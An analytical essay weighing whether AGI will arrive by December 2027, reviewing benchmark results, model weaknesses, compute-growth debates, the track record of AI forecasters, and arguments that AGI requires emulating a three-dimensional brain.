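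It does show that they are worse at seeing. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions. More reasoning hardly helps with these questions, since a model that has misread a picture can reason carefully and still get the wrong answer. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

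AI's poor vision is improving too quickly to be a good reason to expect a long delay. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 74% for consistency on the visual questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from mid-November, scored 90%. Claude Fable rose from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2. Poor vision limits what AI can do in December 2026, but given these gains, there is little reason to think it still will in December 2027.

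Models are also unreliable because they often guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. Among the questions a model can't answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

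These are shares of the questions a model did not know, not of all its answers. A model that knew the answer to 60% of the questions and guessed on 59% of the rest would answer about 24% of all the questions wrongly. That error rate would still be alarming in a doctor or an accountant.

But the gap between 59% and 4% suggests that guessing depends largely on how a company trains its models, and isn't built into the technology. A model can also lower its rate by declining to answer whenever it is slightly unsure, though it then gives fewer correct answers. Still, a company that wanted its models to guess less could probably do so well within a year.

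### Can AI learn a job?

Some sceptics would accept that all these weaknesses will go away but still think AGI is distant. They define general intelligence as the ability to learn new things quickly, which they think a large stock of skills can't replace. AI companies are spending enormous sums to add skills, but on this view there will always be another task that nobody trained the model to do.

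Language models need far more text than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. A 13-year-old has also learned from years of seeing and handling objects. Models are trained on much that a 13-year-old has never read, such as medical journals in many languages. More importantly, a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Slow learning needn't prevent AGI if there is enough data for everything AGI has to do.

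But there isn't that much data for many parts of a job. No company has trillions of words about how it likes things done, and most of its preferences aren't written down. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it for a graphic. Its graphic was cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The models generally did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding.

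*Humanity's First Exam* offers a similar hint. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing a detail that had been changed. We would expect such errors from a system that relies too much on what it has seen before.

The best evidence against the sceptics is GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Current models can evidently learn quickly from little experience, at least when the rules are fixed and the game responds immediately to every move. A model learning Epoch's house style has neither fixed rules nor immediate feedback, and the same is true in most workplaces.

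Most AI models also stop learning when their training ends. After six months in a job, an ordinary employee knows which colleague to ask and which mistakes not to repeat. A model starts each session with only what it learned in training, plus whatever notes someone has saved for it. The tests of office work mostly don't measure this problem. In AA-Briefcase, a model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its earlier submissions, even from the same project.

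AI companies have two partial solutions. They can give models better notes and longer working memories, which helped Astra enormously in the ARC games. They can also keep replacing the models with newer ones. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out between then and late November. A business that uses AI gets a better model every few weeks, but the new model has no memory of working there.

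This is the hardest to dismiss of the weaknesses covered so far. Vision scores have risen sharply from one model version to the next, but none of these tests shows a model getting steadily better at a particular job over several months. If AGI has to do everything a well-educated adult can do, it has to be able to improve in this way. Someone might find a better method at any time, though, and faster AI research would make this more likely.

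### Physical work

If AGI has to do physical work, it is very probably more than a year away. Companies that build language models could start with trillions of words people had already written. No comparable record exists of how to fold laundry or fix a boiler, so robots have to collect much of their data by trying tasks in real time, and they break things along the way. Simulated practice helps, but simulators are least accurate with things like cloth and wet surfaces.

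Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable machine. Google began its project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened fully driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020. Driving is also a fairly narrow job, since roads have markings and written rules, and the car doesn't have to do other kinds of physical work.

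AI systems that did research much faster than people could shorten the time this takes by designing better robots and better ways to train them. But they couldn't speed up every step equally, because factories take time to build and a durability test may have to run for six months. This argument doesn't apply to definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

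People sometimes make a similar argument about AI in general, that building, testing and deploying it will take years. Building does set a limit, because a large data centre takes a year or more to construct. Any model that a company finishes training by December 2027 will therefore probably run on chips in buildings that exist or are under construction now. Testing evidently doesn't take years, since three companies released 16 models in four months.

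Deployment may be slow, partly because of cost. Kan and colleagues point out that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. That is a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform the economy within months, but not to doubt that it will exist.

### Is computing power about to stop growing?

AI has improved largely because companies have trained models with ever more computing power, so progress would probably slow if that growth stopped. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let language models run with less memory, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that this growth was about to stop. He had argued earlier, commenting online as tim_dettmers, that a structure as dense as the brain would overheat if built in silicon.

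*Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) approvingly reproduces Dettmers's main complaint, that people treat AGI as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical". A chip has to move data as well as do arithmetic, and moving data takes time and energy. Each equal step of progress in AI also needs a multiple of the resources the last one did. This can continue as long as chips keep getting much cheaper for the work they do.

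Tim Dettmers thinks GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. In his view, the later gains came from changes that engineers can make only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4, and there isn't much room to go lower. He expected perhaps one or two more years of scaling, which means it would end between December 2026 and December 2027.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives his argument some support, though with a later date. Its model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and assumes that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. On that assumption, GPUs of the current kind stop improving between 2027 and 2035. The model predicts only how fast a GPU does arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, so it doesn't count the gains from using numbers with fewer bits.

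Dan Fu replied to Dettmers a week later. He leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on GPUs, at Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more out of the same chips. By his account, leading training runs often used only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and the figure was often below 10% when finished models were answering users.

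Training could use chips much more fully, but the gains would run out quickly. Raising utilization from 20% to 60% would triple effective computing power, which equals only 14 months of growth at the current rate of about 2.5 times a year. Even perfect utilization would equal about 21 months of growth. The chips are idle largely because they are waiting for data from memory, which is the physical limit Dettmers wrote about.

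Fu also said that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. This point has held up better than his other one. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of that size.

We can now check Dettmers's forecast against a few months of data. Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is a real slowdown, but growth is still very fast.

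These sales figures don't settle whether chips are improving, since companies can also increase the total by buying more chips of the same quality. Dettmers argues that this gets too expensive if the chips don't improve. But Epoch also estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects that pace to slow, but so far chips are still getting better at running AI quickly.

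Dettmers could still be right, since his deadline is December 2027. But even if computing power stopped growing then, that would be too late to prevent AGI from arriving earlier. METR also found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Hardware limits are a much better argument that AGI will take a long time if it doesn't arrive in the next few years.

### What are the odds?

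None of these arguments produces a date, so forecasters have to weigh them against the speed of recent progress.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, recently moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Surveys of researchers give much later dates, but the largest is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled view.

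| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it predicts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028, without a major slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
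| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | "General" AI | November 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Late 2023 | AI better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

The Metaculus figures may also be out of date, because they predate METR's report, which has led other forecasters to change their estimates substantially. The forecasts change often. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The group's changes, including November's, have mostly been towards earlier dates, and in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most other forecasters had also expected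 progress to be slower than it was. Still, a forecast that moves by more than a year in three months is weak evidence for whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

The AI Futures Project has the most aggressive forecast in the table, a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. That still leaves a 35–65% chance of a later date, even without a deliberate slowdown. If we take the midpoint, 50%, and assume a one-in-five chance that a slowdown pushes the date past 2027, the chance of arrival before 2028 falls to 40%, leaving a 60% chance of a later date.

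These odds are for AI that beats top experts, and the odds for AGI in the ordinary sense should be higher. How much higher depends largely on whether AI can learn a job as people do, and nobody has published a good forecast of that. It is reasonable to think that AGI is probably more than a year away, and even some people with the shortest timelines could accept that. Being 99% sure would require much stronger evidence than test scores that may be out of date by spring.

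## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

People who predicted that AI would overtake humans within a year or two have been wrong so far. Sceptics have a poor record too, mostly because AI passed particular tests sooner than they expected. These records can't settle whether AGI will arrive by December 2027, but they give some idea of how large forecasters' errors tend to be.

### Forecasts that came too early

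AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one of those came true.

Elon Musk made the boldest of the failed forecasts, predicting that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that deadline, the best models still couldn't do the work of Epoch's staff to Epoch's standard. The Ledger also records a miss for Sam Altman, who predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

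Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This growth shows that he was wrong about hospitals needing fewer radiologists, but it doesn't measure how much software improved at reading scans. His mistake is therefore a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of how fast AI will replace workers than forecasts of how fast it will improve.

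In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen. But Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company may have passed 90% somewhat earlier, but if it took the full 18 months, that was three to six times as long as Amodei had predicted. Anthropic is also only one company, and it has every reason to use its own model. Still, anyone who dismissed the prediction as absurd in late 2025 was also wrong.

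The Ledger's one success was a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard that year with 35 points out of 42. The Ledger credits the prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had a bet on it with Paul Christiano. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Counting the prediction as a success leaves out that neither had said it would probably happen.

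The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably wrong more often than careful ones, so its success rate of one in five does not apply to AI forecasts in general.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will probably be the next prominent failure. Redwood Research wrote in a post that it expected the forecast to be clearly false by mid-2027. But in the same post, it expected AI to speed up research engineering at the leading companies only about twofold by early 2027, and Anthropic's staff already estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Even if they are exaggerating a lot, Redwood's number may turn out to be too low.

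### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics made their clearest recent mistake over ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In spring 2025 most language models scored 0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% that May, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper on the test. Some sceptics concluded from these scores that language models were making hardly any progress towards general intelligence. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

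As with the office projects, when one wrong step ruins the answer, a model can improve a lot while its score stays low. If a puzzle takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1% of such puzzles. At 70% per step it will solve 3%, at 90% it will solve 35%, and at 99.5% it will solve 95%.

ARC-AGI-3, the test made up of small games without instructions, followed the same pattern, but faster. The best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026.

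| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores come from posts by Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize for Astra's.

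The setup had already made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled once engineers let it keep its hidden reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

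Some of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore due to the setup. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and even Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of that.

ARC Prize's staff were also too cautious. Before the launch, they guessed that AI would keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could win. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the typical human player.

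High scores on ARC-AGI-2 no longer require a giant data centre. ARC Prize runs a contest in which programs must work offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Another entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest GPUs (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). That entry took a lot of engineering specific to the contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a high score from a publicly available, general-purpose model.

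Sceptics who were wrong about ARC scores may still be right about AGI. On the day Astra came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its result was impressive but not proof of AGI. He suspected it would do best where answers can be checked and have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world work. Epoch's tests over the next two months went much as he expected.

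### What did forecasters expect of 2025?

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Because they all answered the same questions, their forecasts are harder to cherry-pick than famous mistakes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
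| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with some too high and others too low. The big surprise was AI revenue, which the forecasters underestimated by almost half, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

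Respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, so we can't tell which of them is right from a year of accurate benchmark forecasts.

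### How has *AI 2027* held up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets out a far more detailed scenario than most forecasts do, and members of the team have since graded it against events. They express the result as a pace. If the scenario put something 12 months away and it took 16, the pace was 75%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures for overall pace, about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% by July, average very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, barely above the scenario's starting point of 72%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

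In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. By then they had dropped some of the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The SWE-bench prediction was one of the scenario's least accurate, so dropping it may explain part of the improvement. They also admitted that the section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and make acquiring chips a high priority, but they saw no sign of this.

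The authors are grading their own work, so a second opinion is useful. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* comes from forecasters who contributed more conservative estimates to the original project and found its scenario far-fetched. By April 2026, they thought many of the scenario's details were uncomfortably close to reality. For example, the scenario described an AI that became good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, which is how Anthropic explained the hacking skills of its Mythos model. But FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many of the details came true, and it moved its own forecast for superhuman coding earlier by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

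### Did its authors delay their forecast to 2034?

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, gave the early 2030s as his new date for AI that codes autonomously, "as opposed to 2027", and 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence.

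The authors had moved their forecasts later, but by much less than seven years. The coverage confused the most likely year with the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. When the authors published *AI 2027*, their most likely year was 2027 and their medians were later.

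According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the publications compared that old most likely year with a new result closer to a median. They also took the new result from a website that showed Lifland's settings by default, but attributed it to Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner. Comparing 2027 with 2034 is also a mistake, because the first date was for automated coding and the second for superintelligence. In the discussion below the article, the team said it had written to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error.

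The table lists the milestones separately. The superhuman coder can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The automated coder is a slightly lower bar, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Type of forecast | Forecast |
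|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | Median | Lifland: 2030 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Median | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Median | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | Median | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Lifland: January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | Median | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 |
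| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Likely year | All authors: 2027 |
| AGI | April 2025 | Most likely year | Team: 2027 |
| AGI | April 2025 | Median | Kokotajlo: 2028; Lifland: 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | Median | Kokotajlo: December 2030; Lifland: January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | Median | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| AGI | November 2026 | Chance before 2028 | Team: 35–65% |

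On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Forecasts from August 2026 onwards assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Previous forecasts were unclear about this, so some of the subsequent shift towards earlier dates may come from the change in wording.

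In 2025, forecasters had a sensible reason to move their predicted dates for AGI later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two-thirds of the gains from the first reasoning models to giving them more time to think. Companies couldn't keep increasing thinking time at that rate without many more chips, so analysts expected progress to slow.

METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. By April 2026, Kokotajlo thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier again. After METR's report in the autumn, the team's forecast for AGI was roughly back to Kokotajlo's original median of 2028.

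Over a longer period, both men have moved their forecasts earlier by decades. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021.

### How much do failed predictions count?

A common argument against AGI in 2027 is that people have often said it was a year away and have always been wrong. We can turn this record into a rough probability with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If people predicted AGI "next year" ten years in a row and were wrong every time, the chance for the following year is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

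The estimate depends heavily on when we start counting. If we count the 70 years without AGI since AI became a research field in 1956, the chance of AGI arriving in the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. If we count only the four years since the release of ChatGPT, it is 1 in 6, or 17%. We can't determine from the record which starting point is right.

The rule is also bound to fail in the year a breakthrough happens. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had gone 166 years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. The rule would have been a good guide in each of those years, and it would have given 2026 a 0.6% chance of a proof.

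More importantly, the calculation leaves out everything we know about AI today. A chance of 1 in 12 means odds of 1 to 11. Suppose what we now see, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, is five times as likely in the year before AGI as in an ordinary year. The odds then rise to 5 to 11, a chance of 31%. If it is twenty times as likely, the chance is 65%, and if it is only twice as likely, 15%. Most of the disagreement is about that multiplier, and counting old failures doesn't help us choose it. The absence of AGI in 1990 is no evidence against someone who expects it in 2027, because they never expected it to arrive in 1990.

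We can't check most of the evidence from inside AI companies, so we have to decide whose judgement to trust, and Musk's failed forecast is a good reason to trust his less. Mowshowitz therefore went a little too far when he wrote in November that "past predictive failures are not what is important."

Past errors can also help us adjust a new forecast. If recent progress continues in a straight line, the superhuman AI researcher arrives as late as September 2027, ten months after Lifland and colleagues made the forecast. If events move at 75% of the forecast pace, as they did for *AI 2027*, it arrives in December 2027, and at 65%, in early 2028. If it takes three times as long as forecast, which is the more generous reading of Amodei's mistake, it arrives in May 2029. These corrections add between a few months and two years, which is enough to put AGI more than a year away, but not decades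 away. They might also be in the wrong direction, since the same forecasters' most recent big error, in August, was to expect too little progress.

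## What is the argument from flat chips, and does AGI require copying a brain?

Allowing for past forecasting errors might move the date of AGI by a year or two. The argument from flat chips, if it were sound, would move it by decades or rule AGI out altogether. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. AGI requires emulating the human brain.
2. The brain's abilities depend on wiring that uses all three dimensions.
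3. Flat circuits cannot provide that wiring at a feasible cost.
4. Therefore, AGI on silicon is far off or impossible.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly too far. They would rule out AGI on flat silicon, but it might still be possible on a chip with many layers. Calling AGI impossible also assumes that the cost will always be too high.

People who make the argument often say only that brains are three-dimensional and chips are flat. This leaves out the first premise, which the argument needs to reach any conclusion about AGI.

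### Who makes the argument?

Jyotiprakash Mishra, of the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India, gives the fullest version of the argument from flat chips in *The Dimensionality Gap*. He describes three barriers to emulating a brain on ordinary chips. The communication barrier is that signals which cross the brain in three dimensions have to share the fewer routes available on a flat surface. The serialisation barrier is that a chip has to update a neuron's thousands of targets through its memory, which is too slow. The energy barrier is that a chip uses far more energy per operation than a synapse does. Only the communication barrier is about flatness, because a three-dimensional chip could still have slow memory and high energy use.

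Mishra's title calls these "barriers to AGI", and his abstract begins by challenging the assumption that bigger models and more GPUs will eventually produce human-level intelligence. But his calculations are all about emulating a brain, and he presents the results only as lower bounds on the cost. He says they don't address other routes to AGI, such as scaling up language models or inventing new algorithms. He also doubts that an emulation would be enough, since general intelligence may require a body or a social upbringing. So he defends the claims about wiring and cost, but not the premise that AGI requires emulating a brain.

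He also doesn't think engineers should give up. He proposes stacking layers of neuromorphic circuits, whose parts imitate neurons, and linking them with light. The first such device, which nobody has built, would have a billion neurons, about 1% of the number in a human brain.

Tim Dettmers comes closer to holding the whole argument. In comments posted as tim_dettmers, he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". One reason was overheating. He also thought nobody could manufacture a silicon structure as dense as the brain. Three-dimensional memory added only a few layers, and so many of the chips were defective that it was barely worth making. He didn't think biologists could build a brain from scratch either, because their instruments are too big to measure so many tiny, closely packed parts. The one possibility he left open was quantum computing, in the mid-2030s.

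However, Dettmers defined AGI strictly, as a system that answers as a competent person would and makes no "silly" mistakes. He accepted that machines might become superior to people in many ways, but thought such an intelligence would be too unlike a human's to count as AGI. If the definition had allowed stupid mistakes and only required a system to solve problems better than people on average, he would have given roughly the same forecast as a fellow researcher instead of calling AGI impossible.

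Dettmers's definition requires AGI to closely resemble human intelligence, so it is unsurprising that AGI might require something like a brain. But a machine could take over most office work and still fall short of his definition because it miscounts coffee mugs, so it would not prove him wrong.

### Does human-like thought need living tissue?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, of the University of Edinburgh, thinks that brain-like cognition takes too many resources in anything but living cells. She argues this in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

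Philosophers often say that a computation doesn't depend on what carries it out. Morse code, for example, works equally well as flashes, beeps or pencil marks, because only the difference between short and long matters. Chirimuuta asks what is possible in practice. Nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that engineers could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material and that accounts for everything scientists have found the system can do.

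She argues that the brain fails this test because evolution favoured efficient use of resources. If you signal with your arm and only "up" and "down" count, each signal carries one bit. If every angle counts, each signal carries much more, but the code then depends on how arms move and would be hard to transfer to a candle. Similarly, a brain that processed information only with spikes would waste most of what its cells can do. Neurons take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, so their chemistry probably evolved to process information as well. If so, a description of the spikes alone leaves out too much, and one that includes the chemistry requires too much computation to run on a chip.

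She is probably right that the brain's chemistry matters, but her case that reproducing it would take too much computing power is weaker. She doesn't estimate how much would be needed, and suggests that someone should. She also says that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail a model can leave out, and mentions a very simplified model of part of the cortex that did surprisingly well.

A system can also depend heavily on its materials while doing a job that is easy to do another way. An old thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends when heated because one expands more than the other. A digital thermostat does the same job by measuring the temperature and comparing it with a number, without simulating the metals. Evolution may have used chemistry because it required the fewest resources in a creature made of cells, and that tells us little about the resources a machine would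 need for the same job.

Even if Chirimuuta is right, her conclusion applies only to human-like AGI, by which she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She doesn't rule out that neural networks might have an "alien" form of intelligence. If such an intelligence could do everything a well-educated adult can do, it would be AGI by most of the definitions in use.

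Her argument also doesn't depend on the chips being flat. She thinks synthetic biology is the only feasible route to human-like AGI, and that it is currently unrealistic. If so, Mishra's stacked chips would fail too, because they would imitate the brain's electrical signals and leave out most of its chemistry.

### Can anyone model a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out their reasoning. They think the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour. But they say no such model is possible for complex systems like the brain. The behaviour of these systems depends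 on a long history, and averaging that behaviour loses essential information. An approximate model would also fail, because its predictions move exponentially further from reality.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody can model a brain with today's mathematics. Computer scientists have proved that some things are impossible. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind that the necessary mathematics will never exist, and they appeal instead to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

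Rapaport also objects that AGI doesn't have to be perfect. People drive with an incomplete picture of the road and sometimes crash, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. Human abilities also vary widely, so an AI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

Growing errors may not matter, as weather simulations show. A simulated atmosphere soon stops matching the real one, so nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, but the simulation can go on producing realistic weather. An emulation of your brain would probably also soon stop predicting your exact words, but it could still go on talking as sensibly as you do. An AI that doesn't copy anyone avoids this problem because it has no original to match.

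Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. His reply shows that they haven't ruled AGI out, but it doesn't show that AGI is near. In 2023 he thought that ChatGPT only seemed to understand what it wrote, and that AGI would need other methods in addition to language models, such as explicit rules for common sense.

The four positions differ on whether a three-dimensional chip would help and on whether AI needs to copy a brain at all.

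| Who | What stops chips from copying a brain | Would three-dimensional chips help? | Could AI match people without copying a brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra, *The Dimensionality Gap* | Communication, memory speed and energy | Yes, with optical links | Possibly |
| Dettmers, as tim_dettmers | Heat and manufacturing | Only if someone could make and cool them | Perhaps on average, but not without silly mistakes |
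| Chirimuuta | The cost of reproducing the brain's chemistry | No | Not in a human-like way |
| Landgrebe and Smith | The lack of suitable mathematics | No | No |

Mishra emphasizes flatness the most, but he leaves open whether AGI requires emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith insist that it does, but they would object just as strongly to a solid cube of silicon. A defender of the whole argument therefore can't simply combine these authors' conclusions, because some of them reject premises that others need.

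### Copying a mechanism or doing its job

Not all sceptics think AGI requires emulating a brain. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. But according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he listed three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The argument from flat chips works only if AGI requires duplicating a brain.

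Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shows why copying can be a bad way to get a job done. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he describes two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip doing the multiplication, tracking how thousands of transistors and wires affect one another. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. If we judged laptops by how well they simulate calculators, we would badly underestimate their ability to do arithmetic.

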